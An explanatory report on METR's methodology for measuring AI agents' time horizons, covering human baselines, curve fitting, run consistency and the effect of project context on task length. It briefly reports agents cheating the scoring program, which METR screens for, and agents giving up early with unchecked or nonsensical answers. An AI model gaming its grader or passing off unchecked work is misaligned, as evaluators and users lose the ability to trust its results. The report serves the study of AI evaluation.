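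When a person gives up on a task, METR leaves the attempt out of its estimate of the task's length, but when an agent gives up, METR counts the run as a failure. In a sample of 32 failed runs by o1, half failed because the agent gave up early, submitting either a nonsensical answer or one it hadn't checked. METR excludes people's failures because many had causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom, but excluding them also makes hard tasks look shorter and the agent look worse. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

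*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents' success rates with those people actually achieve on the same tasks, instead of requiring a fixed 50% at every task length. It acknowledges METR's objection that baseliners had poor incentives to complete long tasks, but argues that imperfect human data is still a better guide to human-level performance than a fixed rate.

On HCAST, an agent succeeds only if it reaches the target score that METR set for the baseliners. Relaxing this threshold can change the results considerably. When Kwa and colleagues gave agents partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of nearly two hours, about the same as the stronger o3 had under the usual rule. They thought partial credit overstated recent models' abilities, because on most tasks it is easier to average half marks than to match human performance half the time.

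### METR's arrangement and its exceptions

For HCAST, people and agents work in the same environment on Vivaria, an open-source platform for evaluating agents. Vivaria provides a secure virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, with the processors the task specifies. Agents act mainly by running Python code and typing commands in a terminal. Kwa and colleagues say the agents had the same affordances as the baseliners, meaning the same tools, files, computing resources and internet access. The researchers also used no prompts or scaffolds tailored to particular HCAST or RE-Bench tasks, which would have been a kind of coaching.

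METR now says that people "generally" get the same instructions and affordances as agents. But METR (2026) reran recent models on new evaluation infrastructure and an expanded set of tasks, so these agents used a different system from the people in the 2025 paper. The change hardly affected the long-term trend. Combining the new results with the old ones for early models gave a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old results alone.

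RE-Bench is an exception to the usual rules because its baseliners could use AI tools and worked for a fixed eight hours instead of toward a target score. METR counts an agent as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR therefore assigns the task length instead of measuring it, and would rate a problem at eight hours even if people made nearly all their progress in three. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the AI tools may have raised people's scores, which would make the threshold harder for agents to reach.

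METR timed its staff on SWAA in a web app that left out the time they spent acquiring context, such as reading the general instructions. HCAST counts that time, so the same work would get a longer rating there. On fill-in-the-blank questions in SWAA, staff could keep trying until they found the answer or chose to skip.

For the agents, METR replaced the usual scaffold with a simple prompt with a few examples. The time horizons of early models such as GPT-2 depend on SWAA, so leaving out the time for reading instructions shortens these horizons and makes progress since 2019 look somewhat faster.

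### What identical conditions leave unequal

A person and an agent given the same files still start with different knowledge. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors working in METR's own repository had to ask about tools and methods, while models consistently had this knowledge but seemed to have trouble with the larger context of a real codebase.

Whether the models' broad knowledge is an unfair advantage depends on the purpose of the comparison. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that to compare two systems' intelligence, one should choose systems with comparable prior knowledge and measure how efficiently each reaches the same level of skill. METR's comparison doesn't meet this standard, but it doesn't need to, because it measures which tasks an agent can complete. Someone who wants a program repaired has no reason to discount what the agent learned in training, unless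 the training data included the solution.

People also read and type more slowly than agents. Long instructions or a lot of routine code can therefore add to the time a person needs for a task without making it much harder for an agent.

Fatigue is another difference. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that researchers can run an algorithm through many trials without tiring it. A person may well be slower in the seventh hour of a task than in the first. Agents have a different problem with long tasks, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit was too low in GPT-2 for METR's scaffold, so METR assigned GPT-2 zeros on HCAST and RE-Bench without running it. This seems reasonable, since the far more capable GPT-3 also scored zero.

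There is also no standard way to convert a person's hours into an agent's tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the token limit is too low, an agent will fail tasks it could have completed. Kwa and colleagues found that all the models they studied did better with larger token budgets, but most stopped improving far below the study's limit. For these models, a higher limit in the same scaffold would probably have made little difference.

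More than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would, assuming the expert costs $143.61 an hour. If METR had matched spending instead, it could have let an agent attempt a task several times and keep the best result, which earlier research found helpful on some of these tasks.

METR has since tried comparing people and agents in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget and people are better value above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each past improvement. Both methods suggested that a 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an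 hour. Six AI models, which could spend up to $10,000 per run, had estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

This approach puts wages, tokens and computing on one scale, but METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain. That figure also differs from a baseline because it includes work on ideas that didn't work out, which took most of the contributors' time, whereas METR's task lengths exclude all failed attempts.

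### Equal conditions or suitable ones?

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare adults with infants or animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what a creature or machine does when tested. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall, and that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

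Removing an obstacle can also support the conclusion that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer, based on work in image recognition. They include giving the machine human limits, such as by passing images through a model of the retina, and giving people the machine's limits. For example, some image classifiers label patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people have to choose from the same labels, they tend to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict, which makes its answers seem less bizarre.

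Researchers can also give each side different materials. In one experiment, they tested object recognition using small pieces of photographs, which they had chosen to suit people. People's accuracy collapsed when the pieces shrank to a critical size, while the machines' accuracy declined gradually. When other researchers let the machines select the pieces, the machines' accuracy also collapsed.

For agent benchmarks, this suggests equalizing whatever affects how much of the task remains to be done. People and agents should have the same target score, number of scored attempts, computing power for experiments and facts about the project, but they can use different editors, keyboards and scaffolds. If the task is to fix a bug, an agent shouldn't fail because it can't operate a mouse, and a person shouldn't have to write commands in a format designed for a language model.

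An unsuitable interface can hide an agent's ability. Kwa and colleagues describe a GPT-3 agent that kept writing its commands in the wrong format, even after a reminder. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research showing that incidental demands like this can mask a model's abilities. A more forgiving interface would have been fair to GPT-3 and shown whether it could do anything useful once its commands ran.

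But a scaffold can also do part of the task. If it reminds the agent to test its work before submitting, it supplies some of the judgment that a baseliner has to provide. METR limits this risk by developing scaffolds on separate practice tasks. Still, its engineers spent two to three weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. METR now chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of tasks, from options that include the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

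People can get extra help too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that comparisons can be uneven when human participants get instructions, practice and attention checks while models get no examples. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) identifies a related double standard, in which researchers often doubt that a model's success shows real competence but rarely question whether its failure shows a lack of it.

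Human scores need scrutiny too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Recording people's actual attempts guards against this, though less well when failed attempts are excluded, as METR does. Human scores also reflect how people perform under particular conditions, not just what they are able to do. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people on abstract puzzles, and the researchers say their averages show how online workers typically do at a particular rate of pay and might change if people earned more only for correct answers.

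How much an evaluator should adapt the interface depends on how the result will be used. A company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how it performs in the software the company will use. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities is more interested in what the model is capable of, because someone else may later build a better scaffold. Kwa and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do.

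### Baselines with and without AI help

Most developers now use AI, so an evaluator has to decide whether baseliners may use it. A baseline without AI measures how much human work a task takes, while one with AI measures how long the task takes someone using current tools. The second is more relevant to whether a company would gain by handing the whole job to an agent.

Suppose a type of task takes a person four hours alone and one hour with an AI assistant. An agent that completes half of these tasks has a time horizon of about four hours if the baseline is people working alone, and about one hour if it is people using the assistant.

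Unaided baselines are better for tracking progress because the standard doesn't change as AI improves. Suppose agents' time horizon, measured against unaided people, rises from four hours to eight, while better assistants halve the time people need for the same tasks. Measured against people using those assistants, the horizon would appear unchanged at four hours. If the assistant could do nearly all the work, the evaluator would mostly be comparing one AI system with another.

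Aided baselines can also go out of date quickly. Birchtree's *An update from the study* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, though METR had only very weak evidence of how much more. An aided time means little unless the evaluator says which tools the person used and when.

Unaided baselines are hard to collect because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Those who agree to may be out of practice, and if that slows them down, tasks will look longer and agents more capable. METR currently forbids AI on HCAST but allows it on RE-Bench, which makes the longest tasks harder to interpret because an eight-hour rating doesn't represent the same amount of unaided work on both.

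### What evaluators should report

Readers can judge a comparison only if the evaluator describes the conditions on both sides. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for AI companies' published reports of their safety tests. Two of its authors work at METR. The standard covers tests of knowledge and skills that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but the paper describes it as fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. It assesses how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is.

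Under STREAM, a company that used a human baseline should describe the people and how it recruited them, give statistics on their performance, explain how their test differed from the AI's, and say how it elicited their performance. For a coding benchmark, the last item would naturally include pay, time limits and permitted tools. A company without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison.

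Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were at least partly met by at least one. The reports met fewer criteria on individual tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

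Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Without the human scores, readers could see that the model had improved, but not that it performed at about expert level.

Even this comparison wasn't properly matched. On a virology test, the model had to choose a single correct answer, while the experts took a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, which favors the model. The easier version can also hide progress between models, since o1 and o3 both scored 59% on it but scored 35% and 44%, respectively, on the harder one.

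None of the three reports included an example question or fully described how the company had elicited the model's performance, so readers couldn't fully check whether the models had worked under the same conditions as the experts.

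## How do contractors' attempts become a task length and a time horizon?

The arithmetic behind task lengths and time horizons is simple. Most disagreements are about which attempts METR leaves out and the shape of the curve it fits.

### From several attempts to one length

METR discards invalid and failed attempts, then calculates the task length as the geometric mean of the remaining times, which is the nth root of the product of all n times. If three people succeed in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the product is 216,000 and its cube root is 60, so the task length is 60 minutes.

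The ordinary average of these times is about 63 minutes, close to the geometric mean. If the slowest person had taken eight hours, the ordinary average would be 193 minutes and the geometric mean 105. Kwa and colleagues use the geometric mean because people's times tend to differ by multiples, so taking twice as long as usual is about as common as taking half as long. They also found that it predicted agents' success better than the ordinary average did. METR has said that ordinary averages would make its task lengths about 25% longer.

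Task lengths are rough because so few people attempt each task. In a March analysis of its modeling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. By the same calculation, the mean of three attempts would usually fall within a factor of about 1.8, so a task rated at 60 minutes could easily have a true length of 35 or 100 minutes. If nobody has completed a task under baseline conditions, METR estimates its length instead.

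### From lengths to a time horizon

METR now runs the agent six times on each task and marks each run as a success or failure, using the score thresholds it set for people. It also uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program, and several reviewers decide whether to change the result.

Tasks in the same family resemble one another, so a large family could dominate the results. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

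METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task length, and the logarithms are natural. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. METR chooses h and β for each agent to make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. The value of β determines how steeply the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one-half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

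The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are (h/t)^β. If an agent has h = 120 minutes and β = 1, its odds on the 60-minute task are 120/60, or 2 to 1, which is a two-thirds chance of success. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the agent's 80% time horizon is a quarter of 120 minutes, or 30 minutes.

| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
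|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 120 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 480 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long humans take. This gives an estimate of the agent's ability in minutes, and adding another agent to the test doesn't change that estimate. A drawback is that the formula predicts the same chance of success for an agent on every task of a given length.

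### Stricter success rates

For any success rate p, the time horizon is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). The 80% time horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% one when β is 1, and a smaller fraction when β is lower and the curve is flatter. In the 2025 data, the 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% one, which corresponds to values of β between 1 and about 0.77. With β at 0.77, the agent in the example would have an 80% time horizon of 20 minutes.

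Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler curve, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. The 50% time horizon is then like a radioactive half-life, and the 80% horizon is about a third as long. METR's estimates of these horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He judged that the two curves fit the 2025 data about equally well.

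Both curves imply very short time horizons at high reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour would have a 99% time horizon of 52 seconds on Ord's curve and 36 seconds on METR's with β = 1. These are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

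The same two numbers, h and β, determine the whole curve, so the 80% time horizon isn't a separate measurement either. As a result, a model's 50% time horizon can fall when its record improves. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even a few make the whole curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

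METR also found that its software had been mistakenly penalizing steep curves, which had the same flattening effect. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. Using other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. When METR tested the curves on task families it had left out of the fitting, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best.

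These choices matter most for the strongest models, because few tasks are hard enough to show where their success rates fall. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The long-run trend is less sensitive to these choices. In the 2025 paper, the 50% time horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

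### Why only successful attempts count

The paper reports 286 successful attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The main text puts the total number of attempts at 558, while an appendix on HCAST puts it at about 460, so the success rate was either 51% or 62%. Only the larger total explicitly includes RE-Bench, but the paper reports 286 successes with both totals and doesn't explain the difference. On the single-step SWAA questions, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts.

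Kwa and colleagues count only successes, partly because some failures have causes that don't apply to AI models. They also say that to use failures properly, METR would have to learn how the chance of success on each task rises with the time people spend on it, which would take many more attempts than it could easily collect.

Leaving out failures can make a task's rated length considerably shorter. Suppose five people would need 3, 5, 7, 12 and 20 hours to finish a task, but anyone who hasn't finished after eight hours stops. METR would see three successes and rate the task at 4.7 hours. If all five had continued to the end, the rating would have been 7.6 hours.

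On a 20-minute task, hardly anyone reaches the eight-hour limit, so this bias should be small. It is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of baseliners succeed. Kwa and colleagues are less confident in the lengths of these tasks and suspect they are too short. Newer models' time horizons depend most on long tasks, so METR may be underestimating how fast AI is improving.

Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for incomplete time records, would partly fix this. It would treat a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours. METR agrees that this would make its task lengths longer. But the method usually assumes that people who stopped would have finished at about the same rate as those who kept working, and this is doubtful if they stopped because they were stuck.

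Random error has the opposite effect on the longest tasks. Some are rated as long only because the one or two people who finished happened to be slow, or because METR's estimate was too high. METR thinks this has made the ratings of most of its longest tasks too high. Its tentative correction would reduce the best models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

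This would roughly cancel ErnestScribbler's upward correction for failed attempts. But METR's analysis didn't account for failed attempts, so it doesn't show which error is larger.

### The human time horizon

METR can also treat the baseliners as another agent and fit the same curve to their successes and failures. Kwa and colleagues calculated a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours this way, although METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. With that limit, their time horizon should be about eight hours, because roughly half of them should finish a task that usually takes eight hours. Taken literally, the 1.5-hour figure would mean that o3, with its time horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals.

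Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low, mainly because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or leave early. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes data on AI progress, cites the same incentive as a reason not to take people's 50% success rate on one-hour tasks at face value.

The eight-hour time limit explains few of the failures. It is more than five times as long as a 90-minute task should take, and if people's times vary as much as METR estimated in March, only about 2% of people would need longer. METR based this estimate on successful attempts, so the true share is probably higher, but it is unlikely to be close to the half who failed. Most of these people must have quit, submitted a wrong answer or lacked the necessary skill.

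Not all of these failures support METR's explanation. Someone who abandons a manageable task for better-paid work might well have succeeded under another pay scheme, but someone who leaves because they are stuck might have failed anyway. Failures caused by a lack of expertise reflect how METR's contractors performed on the tasks they received, but they make the figure a poor guide to what well-matched professionals can do. METR's reviewers saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities, but the paper doesn't report how many. The paper therefore supports the claim that 1.5 hours is too low, but it doesn't show that the right figure is close to eight.

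Excluding failures is another cause, and it would remain under any pay scheme. In the earlier example, a task that should be rated at 7.6 hours appears on the curve at 4.7 hours, with two of the five people failing. Human success therefore seems to drop at shorter task lengths than it really does.

Ord noticed that the human success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than it would with a constant chance of failure per minute. Under that assumption, a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours implies a rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives (Ord mistakenly gives about 6%). The measured rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting their earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the results may combine capable people, who do well even on long tasks, with weaker ones, who often fail on short ones. This would fit METR's concern about poorly matched contractors,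 but we can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right.

### What 50% means from one task to the next

A model can complete tasks longer than its time horizon and fail every time on some shorter ones. For example, o3 completed several tasks longer than four hours, more than twice its time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* incorrectly states that a model's time horizon is based on the longest task it can complete, although the same page later describes the method correctly.

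The GPT-5 agent's six runs all ended the same way on about two-thirds of the tasks near its time horizon. It solved half of these tasks every time and never solved the other half. A 50% chance on every task can't explain this, because six runs would then all end the same way only about 3% of the time.

The same pattern appears across METR's data. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding by Fithian and a coauthor that an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Fithian and the coauthor would have expected about 60% if the runs had been independent.

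This affects how much retrying helps. If runs were independent, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would succeed at least once in four runs 94% of the time. For the GPT-5 agent, the figure can't be much above two-thirds, because it failed every run on a third of the tasks.

On the other hand, an agent that succeeds once is likely to succeed again. Suppose a user needs four successes in a row. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the agent would need an 84% chance of success on each run to get four in a row half the time. With β = 1, this would make the time horizon about five times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

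An 80% time horizon is also ambiguous because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It could mean the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it would solve 80% of tasks picked at random. Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, calculates that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the first is about 21 minutes and the second 0.8 minutes. The second is lower because very hard tasks reduce the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. The second is also more useful to someone who knows how long a task would take a person but not how hard it will be for the agent.

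Moss wrote that METR's method gives the first figure. METR staff replied that it is closer to the second, because METR fits the curve to every run on every task, hard or easy. Moss accepted the correction. A statistician who works with METR used the definition behind Moss's second figure but got 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The statistician suggested that Moss had mistaken errors in METR's estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. The disagreement over 80% time horizons is much larger than the one over 50% time horizons, where Moss's two definitions give the same answer.

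## How much faster is someone who already knows the project?

METR's task lengths estimate how long a task takes someone new to the project. To find out how much familiarity matters, METR had outside contractors redo some work its staff had already finished. The staff had been 5 to 18 times faster. This is the most direct evidence of how much context speeds up work, but it comes from only four comparisons.

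### Real issues from METR's own repository

Kwa and colleagues collected five recent issues, meaning requests for a repair or change, from an internal METR repository. No model could have seen the solutions in training. They split one issue into two tasks because it contained two unrelated pieces of work, which made six tasks in total. They otherwise hardly edited the issues, and didn't require that a program be able to score the results.

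Maintainers graded each solution as they would a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had small blemishes but could still be merged, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Baseliner's time | Baseliner's score | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
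| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 times |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | about 5.5 times |
| 9, first part | 235 minutes | No attempt listed | – | – |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 times |
| 10 | 20 minutes | No attempt listed | – | – |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 times |

The lowest slowdown, from Issue 8 (the one-sentence request about bootstrapping), is too low because the baseliner's solution wasn't ready to merge after 113 minutes. METR usually counts only successful attempts, which would exclude this one and leave a range of 14 to 19 times.

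The other ratios are also rough. The baseliner on the second part of Issue 9 worked on a slightly different version. Three of the four maintainer times are five minutes, which looks rounded. The slowdown on Issue 1 would be 20 times if the maintainer really took four minutes, and 12 times if the maintainer took seven. Each ratio compares one maintainer time with one contractor time, so a single slow contractor could change it considerably. The task that took a maintainer nearly four hours would have been the most informative about longer work, but it has no baseline.

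Context does not explain the whole gap. The contractors' questions about DVC and bootstrapping showed that they also lacked some skills, and METR had presumably hired its staff partly for being good at this kind of work. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an essay on what the paper implies for forecasts, argues instead that a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the gap because the contractors were highly skilled.

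Context helped people both write and grade solutions. When Kwa and colleagues had several people grade the same work, maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91%, while contractors' correlated at only 50% to 60%. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution and contractors took eight, a much smaller gap than in the time they took to do the work itself.

Grading time matters because an agent saves money only if running it and checking its work cost less than having a maintainer do the job. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and each solution takes 3.5 minutes to grade. A maintainer then spends seven minutes grading for every solution they can merge, longer than they would need to fix a five-minute issue themselves. In practice, easier issues were quicker to grade, so grading would take somewhat less time than this.

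### Why the agents' results fitted the contractors' times

METR ran GPT-4o, the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 on the issues, usually five times each. Their time horizons on METR's usual tasks were about 9, 29 and 39 minutes, respectively. If maintainers' times were the right measure of difficulty, every model should have succeeded more than half the time on the half of the tasks that took a maintainer five minutes.

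The table below applies the logistic formula, with β set to 1, to the four issues that have both times. The predictions are only illustrative, and the actual scores are not exactly success rates because they include partial credit.

| Agent | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from baseliners' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (later version) | 79% | 25% | 36% |
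| o1 | 83% | 31% | 43% |

All three results are closer to the predictions from the baseliners' times, although the two stronger models did somewhat better than those predictions. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons may correspond better to a low-context person's work than to a high-context person's. The comparison covers only three models and four issues, so it would be hard to draw a firmer conclusion.

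A likely reason is that an agent, like a contractor, starts with no memory of the project. During the attempt, both have to learn or guess what a maintainer already knows. The contractor's 80 minutes include the time spent learning it, but the maintainer's five minutes don't.

Agents and contractors failed in different ways, however. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten Python files. It was the easiest issue for the maintainers, and a baseliner produced an acceptable solution in 93 minutes, but the agents never succeeded in about 30 runs. GPT-4o averaged 0.02 over 12 runs, which is consistent with one score of 0.25 and eleven zeros. Yet the models could consistently add a missing folder-creation step to a data pipeline. An error message can contain most of the information needed for a fix like this.

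Unfamiliar tools slowed the contractors, whereas the models had trouble with the larger codebase, so contractors' times may stop predicting agents' success. A model that became much better at navigating a codebase could do far better on such issues than contractors' times would suggest.

Stricter grading may also have contributed to the agents' poor results. Their time horizons came from tasks that a program scores, whereas here maintainers could reject code that might have passed a test. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of missing context. METR's *Research Update* (2025), on a later test with real repositories, also raises the concern that some issues may not contain enough context for an agent to solve them.

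### The check on SWE-bench Verified

METR found a similar but less consistent gap on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects such as Django. Its creators kept only issues with clear descriptions and solutions that a program could check. Annotators estimated whether each issue would take under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours for an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. The estimates therefore assume some context, though much less than a maintainer has.

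Kwa and colleagues converted each range to the geometric mean of its two ends, which gave 3.9 minutes for the shortest range and 120 minutes for the one-to-four-hour range. They then checked these figures with seven baselines on six issues.

| Annotators' range | METR's figure | Issues tested | Average baseline time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 4 | 32.9 minutes | 8.4 times |
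| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 2 | 131.6 minutes | 1.1 times |

The results are weak evidence that a few hours with the codebase save most of the time on a short fix and hardly any on a long one. The four short issues took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so one baseliner finished within the annotators' range, and two or three different issues could have changed the average considerably. METR tested no issues from the other two ranges.

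The 3.9-minute figure is also partly an artifact of METR's assumption about the shortest fix time. Annotators said only that the fix would take less than 15 minutes, and METR assumed the range started at one minute. If it started at five, the figure would be 8.7 minutes and the slowdown would be just under four times. The annotators might also have underestimated how long easy issues take for reasons unrelated to context.

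### What context does to the time horizon

Let t be a contractor's time on a task and s an insider's. Suppose first that insiders are c times faster on every task, so s = t/c. An agent's predicted success depends only on the ratio of its time horizon to the task length, so dividing every task length by c divides every agent's time horizon by c. With c = 10, o3's horizon of 110 minutes becomes 11 minutes of an insider's time.

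Every horizon shrinks by the same factor c, so the doubling time doesn't change, but agents reach each milestone log₂ c doublings later. For c = 10, the delay is 3.3 doublings, or nearly two years if each doubling takes seven months.

Kwa and colleagues worry less about constant factors like this than about errors in the doubling time. They calculate that going from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes to one working month takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the past rate. Halving all horizons would delay that milestone by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

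The doubling time does change if insiders' advantage depends on how long the task is. A simple way to describe this is

log s = a log t + b

where a and b are constants. A time horizon of h in contractor time then becomes eᵇhᵃ in insider time. When h doubles, the insider figure grows by a factor of 2ᵃ, so its doubling time is the original one divided by a. If a is 1, insiders are faster by the same factor on every task, as before. If a is greater than 1, their advantage shrinks as tasks get longer, and AI seems to progress faster when measured against insiders.

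Between the short and long SWE-bench Verified issues, the annotators' figures rise by a factor of 31, from 3.9 to 120 minutes, while the baseliners' average times rise by a factor of four. This gives a = log 31 / log 4, or about 2.5.

For models from 2024, METR measured a doubling time of 143 days on its own tasks. Dividing this by 2.5 gives about 57 days. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task lengths come from the annotators, the measured doubling time was about 70 days, which would correspond to a value of 2 instead of 2.5. The models' time horizons give a value of about 2.3. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose from 6.4 to 39 minutes on METR's tasks and from 0.8 to 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified.

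This is an illustration and not an estimate of how fast AI is improving. It draws a line through two points based on six issues, and the benchmarks differ in both their tasks and their kinds of time estimate. The line also fails for tasks that take a contractor more than about two hours and 20 minutes, where it implies that insiders are slower than contractors. Still, the rough agreement supports the explanation that Kwa and colleagues suggest for the faster trend. If the annotators' times are too short for easy issues, weaker models look worse than they are, and later improvement looks steeper.

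### Does the advantage shrink on longer tasks?

*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* applies METR's 5-to-18-times speed difference directly to the time horizon. Tasks that take a contractor 50 minutes, roughly Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, might take someone familiar with the code only 3 to 10 minutes. The post's forecast assumes that the horizon shrinks by a factor of 10 for context and another factor of 5 for requiring 80% success instead of 50%. Together these shorten the horizon by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, which delays each milestone by about 40 months.

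A reader objected that the multiplier is large because insiders apply months of accumulated context to a very short task. The reader expected a capable newcomer to need about two months for a job that takes an insider a month, or perhaps six months in an especially tricky field. Needing context would then add about one doubling, or seven months, to a forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon. The reader agreed that a lack of context would make agents with horizons of eight to 32 hours considerably less useful in the meantime.

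The essay's author accepted that the gap between newcomers and insiders should narrow on longer tasks, but was unsure how to adjust for it. The author pointed out that if the gap does narrow, progress would look more impressive when measured against insiders. However, the tasks so far may have been too short for newcomers to benefit much from what they learn while working.

In METR's four comparisons, the baseliners took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. These differences vary much less than the ratios between their times, which fits reasonably well with the idea that newcomers spend roughly the first hour and a quarter finding their way around. A fixed delay of 80 minutes would make a five-minute task take 17 times as long, but an eight-hour task only 17% longer. The delay probably grows with the size of the task, though, because a bigger job usually requires knowing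 more of the project.

Dividing METR's time horizons by 5 to 18 probably also overcorrects because the multiplier comes from issues written for colleagues, while most of the benchmark's tasks supply the facts an outsider needs. Kwa and colleagues say that this design "somewhat mitigates" the problem of contractors lacking context. Someone who does similar work every day would still be faster than the contractors, but nobody has measured by how much.

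*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that most software development requires a lot of context, so METR should have concluded from its own experiment that it was measuring the wrong thing. It proposes replacing HCAST, if resources allow, with tasks that require as much context as an ordinary programming job, and timing people who already have that context.

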